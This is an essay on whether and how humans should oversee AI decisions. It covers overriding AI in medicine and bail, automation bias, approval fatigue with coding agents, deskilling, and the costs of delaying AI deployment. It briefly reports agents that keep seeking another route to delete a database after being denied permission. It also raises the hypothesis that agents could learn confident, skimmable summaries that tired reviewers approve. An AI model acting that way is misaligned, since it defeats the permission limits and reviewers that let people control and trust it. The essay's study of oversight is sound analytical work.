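| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5%, calculated from the published counts |

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the difference between the assisted doctors and the AI was not statistically significant. It used the same kind of cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, so the better design probably helped. The format of the advice also had a large effect in a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, where a model's standard output gave doctors no significant benefit.

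The counts from Chanda and colleagues let us apply the formula to real doctors. CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, and the doctors ended up wrong in 67 of those, so f was about 10%. CORA was wrong in the other 92, and the doctors ended up right in 31, so d was about 34%. The doctors were about three times as likely to reject an error as a correct answer, but to match CORA's accuracy, they needed to be seven times as likely. A hospital that cared only about the number of right answers should have used CORA alone, but one that valued a corrected error at more than about 2.2 wrongful overrides should have kept the doctors.

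CORA's citations were supposed to help doctors tell good answers from bad ones. When doctors thought a citation supported CORA, they were more likely to give up a wrong answer for its correct one (77% of the time, against 34%). They were also more likely to give up a correct answer when CORA was wrong (15 of 23 cases, against 2 of 25). These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally. But the pattern suggests that the citations made doctors trust CORA more without making them better at judging it, which lowers both f and d.

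Reviewers may follow wrong advice, a tendency known as automation bias, or give good advice too little weight. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong AI advice led people to make errors on questions they would otherwise have got right. It also cites earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion.

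Another recent trial complicates the case for removing doctors. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 generalist doctors cases modelled on real requests for specialist advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved the doctors' treatment plans, but the plans still scored below those of many AI systems alone, partly because doctors left out good advice it had given them. But if the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4.

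The override formula doesn't cover this possibility, because it applies only when one answer replaces another. A treatment plan is a list, so a doctor can add to it without removing anything. For such tasks, a hospital might do better to keep the AI system's plan by default and ask the doctor what is missing.

In at least one trial, human review did not make decisions less accurate. Cohen, in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, reports that 46 doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone on hard treatment decisions. Usually, the performance of doctors with AI falls between that of doctors alone and AI alone. None of these trials, though, had an AI system treat real patients by itself and tracked their outcomes.

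### Committing in advance to follow the AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich wants some decision makers to give up the power to override AI systems. In his talk *Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026), he argued that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore an AI system's advice most often when it would help them most. A doctor who thinks a rash is obviously eczema sees no need to consult the software, even if the rash is one that doctors often misdiagnose. Telling her to listen to the AI when she is unsure won't help, because she already feels sure of her diagnosis.

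Himmelreich argues that decision makers who know they misjudge difficulty should commit in advance to follow the AI, much as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. If they won't commit, he argues, other people may require them to follow it. For example, a hospital could require its doctors to accept the system's reading of a scan. He defends this only for some situations.

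Such a commitment sets both f and d to zero, so joint accuracy equals a. That would have been an improvement for the doctors who used CORA. But the argument concerns hard cases, and a system that is better on average may not be better there. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model that gave good advice overall on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but did worse in complex cases. The researchers then tested 228 doctors on complex cases, which the doctors often managed poorly too. A hospital that required its doctors to follow the model because of its overall record would have applied that rule where the model was weakest, and might have made decisions there better or worse.

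People don't always ignore AI more in hard cases, either. In *Guided By AI* (2024), people exploring data with charts used 57% of the AI's suggestions on a hard task and 50% on an easy one, even though the AI was less accurate on the hard task. The effect was small, and exploring data differs greatly from diagnosis. But this is the opposite of the pattern Himmelreich describes, so a hospital should find out which pattern its doctors follow before it binds them.

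Odysseus knew where the Sirens were, and his sailors untied him once the ship had passed. A commitment to follow an AI system likewise needs conditions for ending it, such as when a patient is unlike those the system was tested on. A hospital that makes doctors follow the system over their objections also needs the authority to do so, and the system's greater accuracy may not give it that authority.

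### Measuring accuracy when outcomes are missing

The formula needs a value for a, and often nobody has a reliable one. A court learns whether a released defendant comes back, but never what a jailed defendant would have done. Banks have the same problem with the applicants they refuse. The missing cases are not a random sample. Suppose judges jail some defendants for threatening a witness in the courtroom, and the files don't record the threats. A model trained only on released defendants will then underestimate the risk posed by people with similar files.

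Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing judges who received similar cases but differed in leniency. They took defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behavior after release was known, and had the model choose which of them to jail until it matched the jailing rate of stricter judges. The model's choices prevented more failures to appear than the stricter judges' choices had. This is good evidence that the model was better at choosing whom to jail, but it doesn't show what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate those outcomes.

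A system can also be accurate about only part of what matters in a decision. The bail model predicted failure to appear, but a judge may also care about violence, or about a parent who would lose a job while in jail. An override that looks like a mistake when judged only by failure to appear can be right once these other concerns are counted.

Scores for treatment plans can have a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues had experts rate a list of possible actions for each case, and an automated grader compared each plan with those ratings. The grader often counted an action as missing if a plan implied it without stating it, which favours a thorough chatbot over a busy doctor who writes briefly. The experts rated harm to the patient and ignored cost. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* notes that in earlier work language models recommended more tests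 and referrals than treating doctors did, at a higher projected cost. A score like this gives a doctor little or no credit for striking out a wasteful but harmless scan.

### New conditions and repeated errors

Even a well-measured accuracy rate applies only to the cases used to measure it. Wu and colleagues had doctors select changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not have affected the right advice. Every model did worse on the altered cases.

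The version of CORA that the 46 doctors used scored only 62.2% on open-ended questions drawn from recent case reports, which its underlying model could not have seen in training. At that accuracy, review improves the results if the reviewer is more than about 1.6 times as likely to overturn an error as a correct answer. The doctors' ratio on the earlier questions was about three. If they had performed equally well on the new questions, their review would have raised accuracy to about 68%. They never answered those questions, and open-ended questions are harder to score well on than multiple-choice ones. But the example shows how the same reviewers could make decisions worse in one setting and better in another.

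Average accuracy also leaves out how errors are distributed. A thousand radiologists will miss different tumours on different days. If 500 hospitals use the same AI system to read scans and it nearly always misses a rare type of tumour, a second opinion from another of those hospitals won't help patients who have it. The system could still be more accurate overall than the radiologists.

A reviewer who notices one such miss may prompt a repair that protects many later patients, so her correction far outweighs a single wrongful override. This weakens the case for removing her. However, the hospitals could find the same pattern by having auditors study a sample of scans, without letting every radiologist override every reading.

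They could also have a second AI system do the checking. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing their own work, which suggests that models from different companies make different errors. The gains depended on a strong model making the final decision. An AI reviewer has to satisfy the same inequality as a human one, and it may do so more easily if it overturns fewer correct answers.

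### What the reviewer knows

Meehl himself described the clearest case for overriding a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone knows he has just broken his leg, that person should ignore the prediction, because the formula doesn't include this decisive fact.

People tend to see too many exceptions to statistical rules. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to such rules when they had also interviewed the person they were judging. Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model that predicted, from the file alone, whom a judge would release. Its choices were better than those of the real judges, who had also seen the defendants in court. What the judges noticed in court seems to have added more noise than information to their decisions.

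Genuine broken-leg cases may be more common in medicine than in bail decisions. Andrew Parsons, a doctor who studies how doctors make decisions, argues in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that choosing a treatment differs from diagnosis because there are often several reasonable options, and the best one depends on the patient. According to Cohen, the choice can depend on whether the patient tends to miss follow-up visits or would accept an invasive procedure. A family doctor often knows such things when an AI system doesn't. But she loses that advantage if she can type them into the system, and extra information helps machines as well as people. *AI vs Doctors* (Divya, 2026) describes a Harvard study of 76 emergency patients in which the AI made the right or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases at first assessment, against 50% to 55% for two doctors. With more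 data, the AI's lead narrowed, as it reached 82% and the doctors reached 70% to 79%.

The legal scholar Melanie Fink thinks people are poor at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy but can give a hearing to those it affects (summarised in Leiden University, 2026). Some facts will reach the file only if a person asks for them. A hearing is one of the few ways to learn that a claimant's medical record belongs to somebody else, or that a borrower has just found a job.

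A hospital or bank could therefore allow an override only when the reviewer writes down a fact the system did not have. That should cut f sharply and keep many of the overrides that matter, but it would also stop reviewers from correcting answers the system got wrong using the facts it had. Where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, the organisation could also leave a random half of decisions unreviewed and compare the two halves to see whether its reviewers help.

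## Why human supervisors miss errors and lose skill

A reviewer who can spot an AI system's errors in her first week may be much worse at it a year later. Her attention drops because the system is nearly always right, and her skill fades because the system does the work she used to do. Whether her checks improve decisions therefore depends on how long she has been in the job as well as her initial skill.

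In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers may automate a process because they think people are unreliable, she wrote, yet they leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Operators end up watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. As the system becomes more advanced, operators may matter more yet have fewer chances to keep up their skills.

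### How supervision decays

Suppose a bank's lending system has improved and now gets 99.5% of applications right, and a loan officer must approve each decision. She reviews 100 a day, so she sees a wrong one about every two days. She has a nearly 50% chance of reviewing 150 in a row without seeing an error.

With so few errors to find, the loan officer's attention falls. Bainbridge cites research on vigilance, dating back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults, but somebody must then notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A loan file gives the officer more to think about than a dial would, so the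 half-hour limit may not apply to her exactly.

Approval then becomes routine. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice, is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system rarely fails. When nothing bad happens for a while, people can slip into what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness". An officer who has found nothing wrong all day has little reason to spend ten minutes on the next file, and her managers have little reason to give her the time.

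People who supervise an automated system also stop practising the work themselves. Bainbridge noted that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. An experienced plant operator could change a setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshot the target and kept correcting. An expert who had spent years only watching might perform like a novice again. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their staff had learned by running plants by hand, which later generations would not have. A bank that automates its officers' work could likewise see no problem until its older officers retire.

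The officer may then have to take over in the hardest case, such as when a recession begins, borrowers stop behaving as they did in the system's training data, and the bank switches the system off. Bainbridge pointed out that when a process needs manual control, something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but somebody who takes over suddenly has no time for that. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct.

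Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, even a rested and well-practised supervisor has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task".

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a team from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, propose that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions:

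- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what results from it. A broken stop button gives her none, and neither does a right to object if her managers always ignore objections.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and the action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. People lack this if they are badly short of sleep, or if the job is so dull that their minds inevitably wander.
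- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their proper weight.

Each stage in the decay of supervision weakens different conditions.

| What goes wrong | Conditions it weakens | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Attention falls | Self-control and epistemic access | The officer reads the file but misses that the income figure is monthly, not yearly |
| Approval becomes routine | Epistemic access, self-control and, in time, fitting intentions | She stops opening the payslips and no longer thinks of checking them as her job |
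| Practice stops | Epistemic access, and causal power if she has to take over | She can't tell whether a small firm's accounts are sound |
| She takes over in a hurry | Causal power and epistemic access | Loans go out before she can understand or block them |

Sterz and colleagues link automation bias and exhaustion to every condition except causal power. Companies often respond to worries about oversight by adding a button that lets the user approve, pause or stop the system. The button supplies causal power, the condition a tired or careless supervisor is least likely to have lost. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) found that the builders of the AI agents they observed had put more effort into letting users intervene than into helping them understand what the agent was doing. This was partly because a confirmation prompt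 is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested how readily people adopt an AI system's wrong answers. Their 1,372 participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that tempt people towards a quick but wrong answer. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others.

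People with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps thinking about the problem.

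In later experiments, participants worked under time pressure, or received payment for each right answer and feedback after each question. Payment and feedback improved performance overall, but a faulty chatbot still made people less accurate. People who trusted AI more surrendered their judgment to the chatbot more often, as did people who scored lower on fluid intelligence or enjoyed effortful thinking less.

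Surrender can still be a sensible way to solve puzzles. If the 25-point gain when the chatbot was right and the 15-point loss when it was wrong stayed the same at any overall accuracy, access to it would help on average as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. But a supervisor's job is to catch wrong answers, and when the chatbot was wrong, people who could see its answer did worse than people who couldn't. The participants were solving short puzzles, and nobody had asked them to check the chatbot, so trained reviewers might do better. The participants' higher confidence is still a concern, because a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to check again.

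### Approving what AI agents do

Programming agents repeatedly ask for approval as they edit files and run commands. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Much of the evidence comes from developers' own accounts. One complained of having to "babysit the outputs". Experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

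A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, a developer who catches all 20 approves 98% of the actions, while one who reads nothing approves 100%. The difference is even smaller with an agent that proposes fewer harmful actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest looking for other signs, such as users spending less time on each approval while approving just as often, or spending no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. These signs are also ambiguous, since a developer may get faster because she has learned what to look for.

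Attentive users also struggle, because agents produce so much text. Passi and Singh describe a study in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer this one trivia question, the agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read it.

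Checking only the final answer is quicker but can miss serious faults. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly's data to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was close enough to be accepted. The scientists discovered the fault only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the number. On another set of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

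A researcher at the laboratory described an even less visible error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs, and the graph looks plausible. These examples show that someone can have time, good intentions and a working stop button and still lack the information needed to catch an error. We can't infer from them how often agents make such errors, and scientists whose job was to test agents probably looked harder than most users would.

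### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

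The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. The doctors may have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate among the rest even if the doctors had lost no skill. The season or other changes at the centres could also have affected the result.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

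| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The difference between the periods before and after AI was not statistically significant in either group. This is better evidence than the Polish study in one respect, because the researchers planned the comparison in advance, but it does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to a detection rate of about 23%, so a modest decline would fit both studies. The Norwegian doctors also worked without AI throughout the final period, and several did 100 or more procedures, so they may have regained any skill they had briefly lost.

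AI may also help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it, but they studied only six doctors, using existing records. Skill loss after using AI is therefore plausible but not established, even in the specialty where researchers have measured it most directly. None of these studies lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's concern, which was about people who had watched a machine for years.

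### Green: justify using the system at all

Ben Green studied 41 policy documents on government use of algorithms and concludes that the policies assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his 2022 warning that oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can answer criticism of a faulty system by pointing to the official who reviews its decisions, then blame that official when the system fails.

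Green argues that before an institution adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all and show that the people assigned to oversee the algorithm can do so. For example, a welfare office would have to test whether its caseworkers catch wrongful refusals before offering their review as a safeguard.

This is a good reason to reject untested oversight, but not for going back to letting caseworkers decide alone. Caseworkers make mistakes too, and a fair test would hold them to the same standard as the algorithm. If the algorithm did better and the caseworkers' review added nothing, the evidence Green asks for would support running the algorithm without review, unless there were other reasons to keep a person involved.

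### Brandwine: use human approval sparingly

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, argues that companies rely too much on human approval. In a June 2026 interview, he compared people who approve AI agents' actions to a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but tunes them out after weeks of false ones. He said reviewers start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*).

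Amazon limits in advance what each agent can do and forbids some destructive actions. Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible even if nobody approved the action. CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond ‘Human in the Loop’* (2026) describes this approach as moving people from approving actions to designing the system.

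Brandwine's account of fatigue fits the research on vigilance, but he based it on experience rather than measurements, and his alternative also has weaknesses. He described agents that keep trying to delete a database, looking for another way when told they lack permission. Explaining to the agent why the deletion would be harmful worked better, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. Holding an employee responsible afterwards may make her more careful when she sets up an agent, but it won't restore a deleted database.

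Amazon still relies on human approval in places. After a series of incidents, it began requiring senior engineers to review AI-assisted code, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon attributed one incident to an engineer who followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The reviews fit Brandwine's view if senior engineers see only a few important changes, but engineers who have to approve changes all day will face the problem he described.

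Some research supports having people handle only the uncertain cases. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people choosing from these sets made more accurate decisions. A loan officer who reviews only the doubtful applications will also encounter errors more often, which should help her stay alert.

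Requiring human approval less often can reduce fatigue but make skill loss worse, because supervisors get less practice. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. A loan officer who never handles ordinary loans may lose her sense of what one looks like, and so may be worse at judging unusual ones.

In complaining that people are inconsistent, Brandwine also overlooks a benefit of inconsistency. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in how people work is an asset, because few of the usual safety measures would work without it. For example, an operator who departs from a procedure that doesn't fit the situation may prevent an accident.

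### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi: redesign agents around the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers to give the overseer's mental limits as much weight as the agent's abilities. They propose that agents group related actions for review and leave simple checks to software, and that employers provide breaks and rotate staff. Employers should also stop rewarding reviewers for volume and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. The last two changes protect fitting intentions, which better software can't do.

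They also describe how tired reviewers could make future agents harder to oversee. Developers often train or select agents based on whether people approve of their work. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could favour agents that write them, making careful review even less likely. This is a hypothesis, but it gives developers a reason to check approvals against independent evidence before training on them.

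One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a long series of actions that the user must authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is stronger than the evidence from colonoscopy, where the best-designed trial found no lasting loss of skill. The case for redesign doesn't depend on that claim, because fatigue and information overload are problems even for reviewers whose skills are intact.

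### Which remedies have evidence, and what they cost

Some experimental evidence supports making people reason before they approve a machine's answer. People who see the answer first tend to notice the evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people think about a case for some time before deciding partly countered this tendency, though people were less willing to accept the system. However, in the dermatology trial of the AI system CORA, doctors committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, and some still switched from correct answers to its wrong ones.

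The larger drawback is time. If a loan officer needs ten minutes to form her own view of a file and two minutes to check the system's summary, 100 files would take her nearly 17 hours instead of a little over three. The bank would lose most of what it saved by automating. It could instead ask her for an independent view on a random sample of files, which would keep her in practice and show how often she disagrees with the system.

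An employer could measure a reviewer's attention directly by inserting known mistakes into an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who met system errors during training became better at spotting them later, but they also note that training has had inconsistent benefits. That research is about training, so it doesn't show that planting errors keeps people alert on the job.

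An employer would also need many planted errors to learn much about one person. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Somebody also has to make sure the planted errors she misses never take effect. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers who know about the test might likewise reject good work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who recommend planted errors, acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

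Regular practice without AI is the obvious remedy for skill loss, and Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. The colonoscopy studies did not compare doctors who kept practising unaided with doctors who stopped. The Polish doctors did an average of 34 unaided procedures each in the three months after AI arrived. If their skill did decline, that much practice was not enough to prevent it.

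Practising without AI to maintain skill can also harm patients. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they didn't. If a hospital with similar results did one in ten colonoscopies unaided, it would miss adenomas in about 12 more patients out of every 1,000 than if it always used AI. The harm could be much smaller elsewhere, since the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found no more polyps with the same brand of software than without it.

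Simulators avoid this risk. Bainbridge thought that a simple one could teach a plant's basic behaviour, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training the people who oversee them.

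## The cost of waiting: lives, growth and rivals

A human check takes time even when it works, and people may die or lose income in the meantime. A loan officer delays a decision by minutes, a regulator can delay a product by years, and a government that halted AI development would delay everything the technology might do. Opponents of such delays argue that waiting causes deaths and lost income, that developers should be free to release a new technology unless someone shows that it is harmful, and that a country or firm that waits will lose to one that doesn't.

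### When waiting is worth it

Let Δp be the amount by which waiting cuts the probability of a disaster, C the harm the disaster would do, and B the benefit lost by waiting. Waiting is worthwhile if

Δp × C > B

Suppose an AI system for hospitals would save 1,000 lives a year, and another year of testing would cut the probability of a disastrous failure by one percentage point. Waiting would save more lives than it loses only if the disaster would kill more than 100,000 people. If it would kill 50,000, the extra year would prevent 500 expected deaths but forgo 1,000 saved lives, so the hospitals shouldn't wait. If it would kill 1,000,000, the year would prevent 10,000 expected deaths, so they should.

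A second year of delay needs its own justification. If it cut the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, it would prevent 500 expected deaths even in the million-death case, and the hospitals should not wait the extra year.

The rule treats all losses alike, which is doubtful when some are irreversible. A health service can recover from a bad year, whereas a disaster that destroyed the country would be permanent. People can give such a disaster extra weight by raising C, so those who agree on every fact may still choose different values of C and disagree about whether to wait.

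Waiting can also be worthwhile when it makes the system no safer, because people can learn how dangerous the system is before they deploy it. Suppose the hospitals plan to use the system for ten years. They think it is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 1.5% chance of killing a million people. If they deploy it now, they expect to save 10,000 lives and lose 7,500, a gain of 2,500. If they first spend a year finding out which it is, they can use a safe system for the other nine years and reject a dangerous one. That gives them an even chance of saving 9,000 lives, or 4,500 on average. But waiting gains them nothing if they would deploy the system whatever they found.

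### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that these would do serious harm. He thought society could deal with most problems after they appeared. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that such deaths were a form of murder.

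Regulators have a reason to wait too long. When an approved product kills someone, people know who the victim was and blame the regulator. But usually nobody can identify those who died because a good product arrived late.

Andreessen, however, counts only the deaths caused by delaying useful systems. Releasing a dangerous system can also kill people, and his charge of murder doesn't help anyone decide which would kill more. Thierer's position is easier to defend because it allows exceptions. It works well for products whose harms are small, quick to appear and easy to reverse, but much less well for an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the compelling evidence he asks for might not appear until there is an outbreak.

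Delay also reduces income, though a single delay may reduce it by less than people expect. If AI would raise a country's growth from 2% to 5% a year, adopting it a year late would leave the economy about 3% smaller at each later date than it would have been without the delay. That is a large loss, roughly the size of a recession, but the percentage doesn't grow over time.

The people who would gain from an early release may not be the ones at risk. A company's owners and customers could profit from a model that puts other people out of work, or that exposes a country with few hospitals to a new disease. The waiting rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it can favour a release that makes some people much worse off without their agreement. Taxes and compensation could spread the financial gains more widely, but they can't make up for the loss to people who die.

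### Driverless cars

The best case for stepping aside comes from driverless taxis, which make almost every driving decision without human input. By June 2026, Waymo, which Google's parent company owns, had driven 271.3 million miles in five US areas without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% reduction implies about 3 serious crashes instead of 58.

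Waymo produced this comparison itself. Its researchers estimated the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage data in the counties where its cars operate. They counted only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of these are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles, used a similar baseline. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts, because US rules require the company to report them.

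The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person in a new car. The researchers also lacked the data to adjust for time of day, and the cities get little or no snow. These gaps are unlikely to explain a difference this large, since drivers twice as safe as the average would still have had about 29 serious crashes. Waymo hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance.

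Even a small human check can cause delays when many self-driving cars need it at once. Waymo still employs people to help its cars remotely, though they don't steer. According to the company, a car that meets a confusing situation, such as a blocked road, can send a question to a person, who looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a path. The car then decides whether to follow the suggestion. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind, and the delayed cars added to the congestion.

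When its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. By that estimate, keeping a fleet of that size off the road for a year would mean about 45 more such crashes. A faulty software update could affect every car at once, but the company could ground the fleet within hours. The delay would be justified only if the harm from such an update would be very large or the year of waiting would be very informative.

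The objection about imposing risks on others is also weak here. Pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to share the road with these cars, but Waymo's figures show 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. The crash figures don't count the harm to taxi drivers who lose their work.

Driverless cars give less support to the case against all waiting. Waymo tested its cars for years with people behind the wheel before it removed them, so its record is evidence of what can happen after a company waits. Crashes are also easy to count and happen a few at a time. A company deciding whether to release a far more capable AI system may have no similar record, and no chance to build one if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

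### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies the argument about lost lives to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. Many others compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive.

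His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the value of distant years. If AI added only 20 years of life, it would be 33%. If people discount future years at 3% annually, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, his assumptions give a threshold of about 44%.

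He then allows people to choose when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), m₁ the risk after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ the chance of catastrophe today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. Without discounting, the delay that gives the longest expected life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. For a starting risk of 50%, it gives these results:

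| Fall in risk per year of safety work | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The percentages in the left column are shares of the remaining risk. The delays are longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research achieves almost nothing, waiting just lets more people die, and if it is very fast, most of the work is soon done.

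Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it. In most of the cases he models, they should therefore pause for months or a few years between building the system and deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it repeatedly, launching sooner if it passes and later if it fails. Testing improves the expected result even though his simulated tests can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

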